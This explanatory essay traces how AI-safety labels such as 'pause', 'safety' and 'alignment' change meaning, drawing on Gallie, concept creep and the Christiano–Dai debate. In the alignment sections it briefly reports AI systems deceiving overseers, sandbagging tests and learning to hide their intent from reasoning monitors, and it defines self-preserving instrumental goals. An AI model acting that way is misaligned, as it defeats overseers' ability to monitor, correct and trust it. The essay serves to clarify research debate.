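# How the meanings of AI safety strategy labels change, and when that distorts debate

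## What a strategy label says and how its content can change

A strategy label is a short name for a proposed way of reducing the risks from artificial intelligence (AI). A "pause" is a temporary halt to some AI development. "Governance-first" proposals begin with the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use AI, while "alignment-first" proposals begin with technical work on making an AI system's aims or behaviour fit a chosen standard. These labels have stood for different proposals in different years, and two people who argue about "a pause" may have different policies in mind.

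Labels save effort. Psychologists use repeated reference games to study how they arise, in which one player describes an object so that a partner can pick it out of a set. *From partners to populations* (2021) describes how speakers begin with long descriptions and gradually shorten them to labels that the partner understands. In one version, the experimenters replaced the partner with a newcomer after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions and worked out new labels, because the old ones had depended on a shared history. A petition about AI has both insiders and newcomers among its readers, and the newcomers have to guess at whatever a label leaves out.

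### The six components

In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published the Institutional Grammar, a scheme for splitting any rule into its parts. Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, illustrates it with the rule that drivers must stop before the line at a red light. The actor is "drivers", "must" marks an obligation, the action is stopping, the object is the vehicle, and the red light is the condition that brings the rule into force. The grammar also has an "or else" slot for the penalty. The traffic rule states no penalty but still reads as complete, and the same can be true of a proposal about AI. When a rule states no condition, analysts using the grammar assume that it applies under any condition, but readers of a slogan have no such agreed default.

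A full statement of an AI strategy must specify six components: who acts, what the proposal restricts, what triggers the restriction, how long it lasts, who enforces it, and the proposal's aim. (For a strategy label, "aim" means the purpose, whereas in the Institutional Grammar it means the action itself.) Here are two ways to specify them for an invented proposal called "a pause".

| Component | Pause A | Pause B |
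|---|---|---|
| Actor | Three large AI companies, by agreement | Every state that signs a treaty |
| Object | Public release of new models | Training of any model above a set amount of computing |
| Trigger | An outside test finds that a model gives real help in making a biological weapon | The treaty enters into force |
| Duration | 90 days | Until two-thirds of the signatories vote to end it |
| Enforcement | Nothing beyond the companies' reputations | Inspectors in data centres, and trade sanctions |
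| Aim | Time to repair the safeguards | To keep anyone from building a system that people cannot control |

A and B both halt some AI development for some time, so both are pauses. But a company could keep training larger models without breaking A, while B would prohibit any model over the limit. An economist might support A as a precaution with little downside and think B ruinous, while a campaigner might want B and regard A as a publicity exercise. A pollster who asked them whether they "support a pause" would be combining answers about different policies.

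### Four things that look alike

Drift is a change over time in what people mean by a label while the word stays the same. Suppose newspapers in 2023 use "pause" for arrangements like A, and by 2026 the same newspapers use it for treaties like B. Someone who compared only the headlines would conclude that the demand had not changed.

Groups can also use one word differently at the same time, without its meaning having drifted. An engineer might tell her colleagues that she has paused a model, meaning that she stopped a training run overnight to look for a fault, while a campaigner on television that evening calls for a pause and means B. Real cases are easy to find. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "AI security" can refer to protecting AI systems from hackers or to what advanced AI means for national security. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues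 that the several simultaneous meanings of "alignment" hide disagreements about values behind language that sounds technical.

A change of position is different from drift. If a minister speaks against B in 2024 and votes for it in 2026, she has changed her mind, but the word still means the same thing. The two can also happen together. If an organisation gives up on A, takes up B, and still calls what it wants "a pause", the unchanged word hides its change of position.

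Two advisers can read the same draft of B, agree on what every clause requires, and still disagree. If one expects the inspectors to miss a hidden data centre and the other does not, they disagree about facts. They may also disagree about values, such as whether lower risk is worth slower progress in medicine. Clearer wording will not settle either disagreement. A simple test for merely verbal disputes is to ban the word and see what is left to argue about, and here they would still disagree on both points.

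Real disagreement and gaps in vocabulary often occur together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe). The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very capable AI systems, whatever their final goals, will probably adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. A shared glossary wouldn't necessarily merge the camps, since they hold different beliefs about what AI systems will do.

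### How the content changes

The simplest way a label's meaning changes is that new users adopt the word and fit it to their own work. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, trace such changes in how computer scientists have used "hallucination". In 1982, text-processing researchers used it for their system's complete misreadings, which they considered a serious fault. Image-processing researchers in 1985 and 1999 used it for output they wanted, which was literally false but sometimes useful. Today it mostly means a chatbot's fabrications.

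A principle can also split into strong and weak versions, which differ in how much action they demand and on how much evidence. For example, the weak version of "developers must show that a model is safe before release" requires the developer to run some standard tests and report that they found nothing alarming. The strong version requires the developer to rule out every serious harm, which may be impossible for a general-purpose system. Supporters can defend the weak version in debate and then press for the strong one.

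Negotiators sometimes keep a word vague to win agreement. Forty governments might sign a statement in favour of "a responsible pause where necessary" because it doesn't specify what would be paused or what would trigger the pause. If it specified either, some of them would refuse to sign.

When a label is the title of a document, the document's owner can change the text and keep the title. Suppose a company's "Safe Release Policy" promises to halt if a model fails a certain test, and two years later the company replaces the halt with a review. People who cite the policy from memory are then citing a version the company has withdrawn.

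Finally, the possible readings of a compound label multiply, because each sense of one part can combine with each sense of another. "AI security" has at least the two senses just mentioned, and "first" might mean earlier in time or a larger share of the money. These senses give "security-first" four readings, and a third sense of "first", such as a veto over everything else, would make it six.

### Contested concepts, concept creep and strategic polysemy

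In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) asked why people keep disputing the proper use of words like "art" and "democracy" even after noticing that different groups use them differently. His model was an imaginary sport, similar to skittles but without points or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction or spin, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it plays best. He thought democracy worked the same way. Some people use the word mainly to mean that a majority can choose and remove governments. Others give priority to citizens' equal chance to reach political office, or to their continuous participation in political life at all levels.

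Gallie sets out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must praise an achievement. The achievement must be complex, must allow several descriptions that rank its parts differently, and must be open to change as circumstances change. Users of the concept must also know that others contest their use and have some grasp of the rival criteria. Gallie admits that these five conditions don't exclude cases of mere confusion, where users mean different things by the same word and have no real disagreement. So he adds two more. All the users must acknowledge a common exemplar (for democracy, a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality), and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

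Gallie's account predicts that spelling out definitions will not end a dispute over an essentially contested concept. Doing so might improve the dispute, since Gallie hoped that people who recognise a concept as essentially contested would treat rival uses as a lasting source of criticism of their own. He also considered the possibility that some would give up on persuasion and turn to force. "Pause" does not look like such a concept, because it names an action that opponents can describe without praising it, and the supporters of A and B share no exemplar that both are trying to live up to. Giving the two policies different names should therefore remove most of the quarrel over the word. "Safety" is a better candidate, because nearly everyone wants to use the word for their own position.

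A term's meaning can also drift in a consistent direction. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychology's words for harm had been expanding "horizontally" to new kinds of phenomena and "vertically" to milder ones. Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, give the example of "bullying". In the 1970s psychologists used it for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to online conduct, and vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or higher power. Haslam suspected two causes, a growing sensitivity to harm and a fall in violence, which led people to apply the old words to milder cases. He expected the expansion to bring wider recognition of real suffering, but also to trivialise the worst of it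 somewhat.

Later tests support part of this. A study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 found that some of the concepts had broadened. "Addiction", for instance, had moved away from substances and towards behaviours such as gaming. The evidence for vertical creep is weaker. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) describes the findings for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma as mixed. A meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, found no general loosening of diagnostic criteria between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, including autism, did expand. Everyday usage can evidently diverge from the official text.

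The theory of concept creep predicts that words for harm gradually widen in meaning. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" in AI has widened along both of the theory's axes. It is less certain that the theory fits strategy labels, because they name remedies. A label for a remedy might just as well narrow, as Old English *mete*, which meant any food, narrowed to "meat".

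Many words have several related senses. LaCroix and colleagues argue that this polysemy, which is mostly innocent, becomes strategic when speakers keep several meanings available at once because they gain from doing so. In public, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, while engineers usually work with narrow stand-ins, such as a score that a system learns from people's preferences. A developer can take credit for the broad sense and fall back on the narrow one when a critic objects. Polysemy can be strategic without a plan to deceive, since foreseeable effects and institutional rewards are enough. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish it from what political theorists call an empty signifier, a word so indeterminate that it can unite people with conflicting demands. The statement by forty governments is closer to an empty signifier, since it has no precise sense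 to fall back on.

If LaCroix and colleagues are right, ambiguity should last as long as it benefits speakers, and the same speakers should use the broad sense with investors or the public and the narrow sense with critics. Their evidence, quotations from research papers, product pages and headlines, shows that both senses are in use, but not how often any one speaker switches between them. Their definition also does not depend on intent, so almost anyone who gives an ordinary word a technical meaning could be accused of the same thing. They reply that speakers become responsible once misreading by outsiders is practically guaranteed. That standard is reasonable, but it is hard to tell in advance when a term will meet it.

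### How to show drift

The plainest evidence that a label's content has changed is a pair of definitions from different dates. A historian can fill in the six components for a text from 2023 and another from 2026 and see which components differ. Gallie recommended something similar for words of praise, which he thought people understand best by comparing present uses with earlier ones. The method is limited because a definition shows only how its author intends to use the label, and the author may not use it that way consistently.

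Counts of word usage cover far more text. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies them to OpenAI's writing, where "policy" first appeared with terms from reinforcement learning, in which it means the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and later with terms from governance. Mentions of "safety" on the company's website were rare in 2016–2018 and rose five-fold in 2023–2024, by which time the word often appeared alongside "risk" and "security committee". On a larger scale, *DHPLT* (2026) tracks "AI" itself, which in web texts from the early 2010s appeared almost exclusively in connection with video game characters.

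Baes and colleagues measure how broad a word's meaning is. For each five-year period, they sample up to 50 sentences containing the word, and a language model converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The breadth score is the average of 1 − cos(*u*, *v*) over all pairs of vectors *u* and *v*. A rising score means that the word appears in more varied contexts. They also count how often intensifying adjectives such as "severe" or "serious" come before a term, reasoning that if writers increasingly need to reinforce a word, it has grown weaker on its own. By that logic, a rise in phrases like "real pause" or "full pause" could suggest that "pause" has weakened.

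*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The mix of research called "safety" clearly changed, but that could have happened without anyone redefining the word, so these counts alone don't show that its meaning changed.

One way to find out what people mean by a word is to survey them. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, along with similar questions about American politicians. People who saw a question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Over most of the range of actual agreement, participants expected about two-thirds of others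 to agree with them. Marti and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why people often talk past each other. That is a large inference, because two people who disagree about which animal a finch most resembles will still use "finch" for the same bird. With "pause", they might well mean different policies, and the false expectation of agreement would then do more harm.

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* presents a questionnaire that measures how broadly each person applies words for harm, and it offers a closer model for studying strategy labels. Researchers could describe a dozen different halts to AI development and ask people which ones count as a pause. A single survey would show only how people differ at that time. To show that the meaning of "pause" had drifted, researchers would have to ask comparable people about the same cases some years later.

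## How "safety" and "alignment" gained meanings as more people used them

The evidence on how the meanings of "AI safety" and "AI alignment" changed consists mostly of definitions with known dates and the recollections of people who helped choose the terms. Both terms spread much as "hallucination" did, with new groups adopting them for their own work. People worried about human extinction were early users, followed later by engineers building chatbots, scholars of discrimination and government departments.

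"Friendly AI" is older than either term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in the early 2000s to describe a machine far more capable than people that would reliably act for their good. According to one insider's later account, MIRI used "Friendly AI research" to mean the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and steerable, but the name made it sound as if the only task was to give a machine kind motives. MIRI therefore wanted a more neutral name.

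David Krueger, an AI researcher who later became a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, recalls that people worried about extinction began using the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they did so partly to gain legitimacy, since the term also covered keeping self-driving cars from crashing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016, fits his description. It defined the problem as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems, which covers both a household robot that breaks a vase and a machine that escapes human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit the paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

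"AI safety" became less specific as it gained wider acceptance. Yarin Gal, who directed research at the UK institute alongside Krueger, described his field as AI safety but did not apply the label "AI existential safety" to himself. Others had popularised the longer phrase because "AI safety" no longer implied a concern with extinction. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on extinction risk, and that it was more specific to that risk. By 2026, a researcher had told him that they only did alignment, as opposed to the crazy safety stuff. Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The thesis is better evidence than his memories because it records usage at the time.

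### "Alignment" from 2014 to 2018

Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the term "value alignment problem" and explains it as the problem of aligning an AI's preferences with "potentially idealized" human preferences. In 2014 a MIRI research agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, date the first appearance of the noun phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, in work by Yudkowsky and others on the risks of highly advanced AI.

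Yudkowsky's own definition, written for the reference site Arbital, was very broad. He called AI alignment the "overarching research topic" of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He treated "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under debate, and he counted forecasts of how fast an AI might gain capability as part of the field. But he explained the choice of the word "alignment" with a narrower image, pointing a rocket in a particular direction. The entry was created in March 2015 and last updated in January 2017, so the broad wording is certain only from the later date.

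In April 2017 Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, said a talk he had given at Google was about aligning smarter-than-human AI "with operators' goals". This standard differs from good outcomes, because an operator can have bad goals. Two leading figures at one small institute were using "alignment" in a broad and a narrow sense within about three months of each other.

A year later Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, defined alignment narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Suppose H prefers oranges, but A believes H likes apples and goes to buy some. A is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants and is only mistaken about what that is. Philosophers would call this definition *de dicto* (A aims at "whatever H wants") rather than *de re* (A aims at the particular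 thing H wants).

Under this definition, more knowledge would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Working out which actions are morally right is a separate problem. An aligned A could even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano left these problems out because he thought they were much less urgent than the problem of motive and likely to need quite different techniques. He called his definition "extremely imprecise" because nobody knew how to apply words like "trying" to a machine.

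He also recorded how his own vocabulary had changed. He had first called this the "control problem", following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and had reserved "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values. He switched from "control" to "alignment" after some people expressed concern about the word "control". A reader who missed the switch could think "alignment" meant the same thing in his earlier and later writing.

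### The dispute over the starting point

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, objected to the narrow definition and argued about it with Christiano in comments under the 2018 post and again in 2023. Dai held that "AI alignment" clearly had a broader, if imprecise, meaning when it first came into use. He cited the Arbital entry and a 2017 document in which Christiano had defined AI alignment as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. Dai thought that Christiano had then given the term a second, narrower meaning, probably without intending to, and that people should go back to the first.

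Christiano accepted that the Arbital definition was older than his own. He agreed that some people had used the term more broadly, but would accept a stronger claim only if "broader" meant so vague that nobody agreed on what the term covered. He pointed out that nearly every problem people discussed under the heading concerned what an AI was trying to do, and that even Yudkowsky talked about pointing an AI in the right direction. He also thought the Arbital definition was bad because almost everyone in AI, including people who simply make it more capable, believes their work helps AI produce good outcomes, and so would count as working on alignment. He said that people who defined the word that way could hardly complain about linguistic drift.

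What Christiano did in 2018 depends on what the word meant before then. If it began with the Arbital meaning, he narrowed it. If it began with the sense Soares used in his talk, he mostly wrote down what colleagues already meant. If it had no settled meaning, he gave it one. A claim of drift needs an agreed starting point, and the two people who had studied the history most closely could not agree on one. Judging by the documents, "vague" better describes the field as a whole, since usage varied so much even among MIRI's own staff. But Dai is right that a very broad definition was in print more than a year before the narrow one.

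They also discovered that they had been reading "wants" differently. Suppose that H is wrong about his own values and asks for something harmful. Dai said that an AI that obliged him would be aligned in Christiano's sense but not by MIRI's 2014 definition, which required it to pursue beneficial goals. Christiano answered that by "want" he had meant an idealised version of H's wishes that was hard to define. Dai doubted that readers would take the word that way. Someone who remembered MIRI's definition, he said, might read that an expert was cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment and conclude that the larger problem was easier than the expert meant to suggest. By the time of a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano was using the more specific term "intent alignment".

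### "Aligned" as a description of a product

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, predicted the next word of a text and did not reliably follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" could type a list of fruits with their translations, stop after "Apple", and expect the model to continue with "Pomme". OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) described how the company had trained GPT-3 to do what users asked, using example answers written by people and human rankings of the model's outputs. The paper's reason, quoted by Jha and colleagues, was that language models could produce text that was "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user", and so "these models are not aligned with their users."

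Here the thing to be aligned was a product already in use, and the standard was what its users wanted from it. Christiano was one of the paper's many co-authors, but its wording is broader than his 2018 definition. A model that gives a false answer because it doesn't know the true one may still be trying to help, and so could meet his definition. In a later comment, he suggested that training a model to understand instructions better improves its capability, whereas training it to follow instructions it already understands is alignment. InstructGPT's training may have done some of both, and a user satisfaction score would not separate them.

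Researchers who had picked "alignment" because it was more specific than "safety" noticed the change. In October 2022 Soares wrote, in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, that he still preferred "alignment" but that it was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and he might soon need a new word. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes two replacements: "aimability", which means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft", which means choosing goals for it that lead to the best outcomes. It classes almost all technical alignment work as work on aimability. The Arbital definition included both, whereas InstructGPT was about aimability alone.

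### Three concepts of alignment

In a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha and colleagues note that alignment is a relation between two things, so anyone who uses the word should say what is to be aligned and to what. They find three common sets of answers.

| Concept | What is to be aligned | To what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | An AI system's measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions |
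| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, together with their social setting | An outside standard, such as fairness |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, very capable system optimises for | Targets that do not lead it to seize control |

Under task reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, and misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. The InstructGPT usage is an example of this concept. Under social judiciousness, an AI is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Under takeover avoidance, it is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Of the three concepts, this last one has been called "AI alignment" the longest. If a bank's loan software copies the bank's past decisions exactly as ordered, including its habit of refusing applicants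 from poor districts, the software is aligned under the first concept, misaligned under the second, and no cause for concern under the third.

Jha and colleagues go further and argue that progress on one concept can be a setback on another. Their main example is hallucination by chatbots. A researcher concerned with misinformation wants less of it, because systems that do their tasks badly cause harm. A researcher concerned with takeover may object, because the fix makes the system more competent, and they worry about competent systems with bad aims. Such a system might use a better grasp of its own situation to deceive its overseers or to "sandbag", which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

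The example is weaker than it looks, because it shows a conflict between reducing hallucination and reducing the risk of a takeover, which doesn't require two rival concepts of alignment. Under their definition of takeover avoidance, misalignment depends on what a system optimises for, and making a model hallucinate less doesn't give it worse aims. If its aims were already bad, the fix makes it more dangerous. A researcher could therefore say without contradiction that the fix left the model's alignment unchanged but increased the risk of a takeover.

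The size of the conflict also depends on the method. Teaching a model more facts adds to its capabilities, probably much more than training it to admit uncertainty does. Jha and colleagues measure neither effect. They list as an open question how often reducing hallucination also increases the abilities a scheming model would need, so their paper's central example is still a hypothesis.

Two of their other examples are stronger. A recommendation system can maximise clicks, as its owner intended, while making its users addicted or more polarised. It succeeds on task reliability but fails on social judiciousness, and the example requires no speculation about future systems. They also cite OpenAI's 2025 work on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When developers penalise a model for reasoning that looks bad, it can learn "to hide its intent" while misbehaving as before. The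 visible reasoning then looks better, but people monitoring it for dangerous aims lose a source of evidence.

Even these cases do not show that the three ideals are incompatible in the way that "red all over" and "green all over" are, which is the paper's strongest claim. Jha and colleagues reason that if any measure helps one ideal and harms another, no single ideal can unite them. But a drug can lower blood pressure while damaging the kidneys, and "health" still covers both blood pressure and kidney function. Another treatment might also avoid the trade-off.

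They consider the milder objection that the three ideals mostly support one another, and grant that filtering a model's training data can help against both takeover and social harm while leaving the model almost as useful. They reply that tests differ, so a vague word could lead an official to order the wrong one, such as an audit of whether a model can copy itself when the worry was racial bias. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" but does not distinguish between such audits. This is a good reason to say which alignment one means, as they recommend. But ordering the wrong audit is a mistake about what a word means, and it could happen even if the ideals never conflicted.

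They also deny that the three camps differ only in their values. Hardly anyone wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must think it unlikely. This disagreement about facts would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary.

### Whether "safety" has crept

Fearnley and Habli make the fullest case that "safety" has undergone concept creep, the widening of meaning that Haslam described in psychology's terms for harm. They take their baseline from safety science, the discipline behind the safety standards for cars and industrial electronics. The field commonly defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Harm includes damage to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health has traditionally meant death, bodily injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

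From that baseline they find two horizontal extensions, to systemic injustice and to existential risk. As an example of the first, the discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed societal harms, including bias and labour market disruption, alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government that year for an "expansive" definition of AI safety. The vertical extension is to milder harms to mental health, as when researchers propose testing chatbots for their effect on users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology, since a chatbot, unlike a power station's control system, can befriend a lonely teenager.

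The choice of baseline matters as much here as it did for "alignment". Safety science is an older field with its own use of "safety", and Fearnley and Habli say in a footnote that they also count the shift from safety in general to AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", so if one starts with the first people to use that phrase, existential risk was included from the start, and bias and wellbeing were added later. It is also odd to call extinction a new kind of harm, since it is death on the largest scale and safety science has always counted death as a harm. The speculative, long-term character of the threat is newer, as is the fear that people might survive but lose control of their future. The claim that "safety" has extended vertically, to milder harms, is better supported, because minor effects on mood fall outside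 both baselines.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall. They see a benefit for "safety cases", the structured arguments that developers in some industries must make to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. When safety covers more harms, a developer has to say which ones the argument addresses. They count quarrels within the field among the costs. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

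The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar complaint in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). He asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also handling discrimination and the retraining of workers who had lost their jobs. He quotes Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and favours a wide definition that includes human rights and democracy. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who suspected AI bias researchers of trying to broaden any term for preventing extinction. But if Krueger's memory is right, people worried about extinction had themselves chosen a word in 2015 for its breadth.

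Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the wide definition. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice the field often works with a narrower concept, either concentrating on future catastrophes or treating AI safety as a branch of engineering. They ask which concept would be best to have, and judge each candidate by whether it explains what unites the field's typical research and whether it helps reduce harm.

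On the first test, they argue that restricting the definition to catastrophe would exclude much of the field's ordinary work. Research on making models resistant to attack, or on understanding how they work inside, applies to current systems and to many kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. Restricting the definition to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. Their own definition still mostly excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over others, or about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because these questions are not about preventing harm.

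On the second test, they compare imaginary research communities. One funds whatever is expected to reduce harm most, and another considers only future catastrophes. The first should do better because it can fund everything the second can and more. They reply to the worry that work on catastrophes would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. They say it would still get funding whenever it deserved it, though they suspect that it would not always deserve it.

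This comparison assumes that a community with a broad definition would rank its projects correctly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A committee with a broad remit might favour work on present harms because its results are easier to check, even where future harms matter more. A budget reserved for preventing catastrophe could then reduce total harm. Their first argument doesn't depend on this assumption, and it gives a good reason not to separate research that uses the same methods.

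Fearnley and Habli describe a change and leave open whether to welcome it, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not flatly contradict them. The two papers do disagree about "safetywashing", in which a company passes off something else as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a narrow definition would let a developer talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation that would work now. Fearnley and Habli report the opposite fear, that a loose definition lets a developer present a general gain in capability as a gain in safety. Both fears are plausible, because a company that wants credit for safety can use whichever definition fits its record.

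### Two institutes change their names

In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute still had a broad remit. Fearnley and Habli note that it counted psychological effects, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the "safety-relevant properties" of AI systems. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The announcement said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The institute kept its older concern about losing control of AI, and later that year it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research.

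In 2024 the American institute described its purpose as advancing the "understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept the job of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

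Krueger attributes the move from "safety" to "security" partly to politics. Bias had been an early target of safety work on language models, which made it easier for the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry to dismiss "AI safety" as "woke". The renamings differ from drift because the word changed while much of the work continued. The British government removed some harms from the list but kept the aim of reducing risk. In the United States the aim changed as well, because the centre now had to promote American industry. Counting how often governments say "safety" would show the same loss in both countries, despite this difference.

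### Krueger on loose uses of "alignment"

Krueger thinks confusion over "safety" has done limited damage and that "alignment" is the more dangerous word. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) describes several confusions that come from using "alignment" loosely. One is between alignment and assurance, his name for the problem of telling whether an AI is aligned. He argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to the company's staff. Assurance may be the harder problem, because developers shape a model's aims by trial and error, as one trains a dog with treats, and cannot directly check what aims it has learned.

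People also talk as if alignment were all or nothing. Every existing model misbehaves sometimes, so Krueger thinks it is more useful to ask how aligned is aligned enough, and nobody knows the answer. How aligned a model must be depends on its job. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but an agent that acts for its owner unprompted would need to understand the owner's values far better. A researcher who calls today's models "pretty aligned" usually has jobs like translation in mind, while a listener may imagine the agent's job. The remark can also suggest that current methods will keep working for machines much smarter than people, even though those machines might deceive their testers or have a completely different design.

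The last confusion is between solving alignment and preventing catastrophe. An AI can be aligned with someone whose aims are bad, such as the leader of a coup. "Gradual Disempowerment", which Krueger co-wrote, also warns that AI systems might end up aligned with institutions such as companies, which pursue profit and do not fundamentally care about people. Perfect alignment in Christiano's sense would not prevent either outcome.

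Krueger's own terms show how hard it is to avoid the problem. He uses "intent alignment" for an AI that "behaves as intended", while Christiano used it for an AI that tries to do what people want. The assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is intent-aligned by Christiano's definition but not by Krueger's.

He concludes that all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. That is true of the examples he chose, but using "alignment" loosely can also alarm people needlessly. Under the task-reliability concept, any answer that isn't the best possible one is a failure of alignment, so an engineer could truthfully report that a model is misaligned because it writes clumsy summaries. Someone who knows the word from the debate about extinction would think the engineer meant something much worse.

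## What "governance-first" and "alignment-first" put first

Like "security-first", the labels "alignment-first" and "governance-first" can be read in many ways because both words in each label have several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to at least three concepts, "governance" covers an even wider range, and "first" has four meanings that matter for AI strategy.

"First" can mean earlier in time. A government that passes a licensing law in 2027 and starts funding alignment research in 2029 has put governance first, even if the research then gets ten times the money. "First" can also mean a larger share of money or people, so a foundation that starts both programmes on the same day puts governance first by giving it 70% of the budget. It can mean a condition for everything else, as in a rule that nobody may train a more powerful model until researchers can show that it will be aligned. It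 can also be careers advice, and an adviser who tells a law graduate to put governance first may still think that alignment research deserves most of the field's money.

Two supporters of the same proposal could call it "governance-first" and "alignment-first" and both be right. Suppose governments sign a treaty to halt AI development until researchers have solved alignment. Governance comes first in time, because the treaty precedes the solution. Alignment also comes first, as a condition for resuming development.

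### Few uses of the exact phrases

Neither "governance-first" nor "alignment-first" has been used much as the name of a strategy for reducing AI risk. People usually argue about priorities in plainer words. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a forum post by sammyboiz, takes a position that "governance-first" would describe well, but never uses the phrase. ("EAs" are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) MIRI's 2024 strategy update and 2025 fundraising appeal also put policy work ahead of alignment research without using either label.

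"Governance-first" is more common in business writing. In 2025 and 2026, consultants and software vendors typically used it to describe a company that sets up access controls, audit logs and approval rules before it lets staff or customers use an AI system. The company restricts itself, usually to avoid leaks, fines and embarrassing errors. "Alignment" also has a business sense, agreement among managers about goals, so "alignment-first" in a management article may have nothing to do with an AI system's goals.

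There are too few dated examples from debates about AI risk to show that either phrase has changed meaning. The history of the word "governance" is better documented.

### From "AI strategy" to "AI governance"

In the mid-2010s, people who studied the politics of advanced AI often called their subject "AI strategy". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Center dates from 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), the center tried to understand and eventually shape the "strategic landscape of long-term AI development". The Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, grew out of that center. Much of the subject stayed the same under the new name, as it did at the renamed safety institutes.

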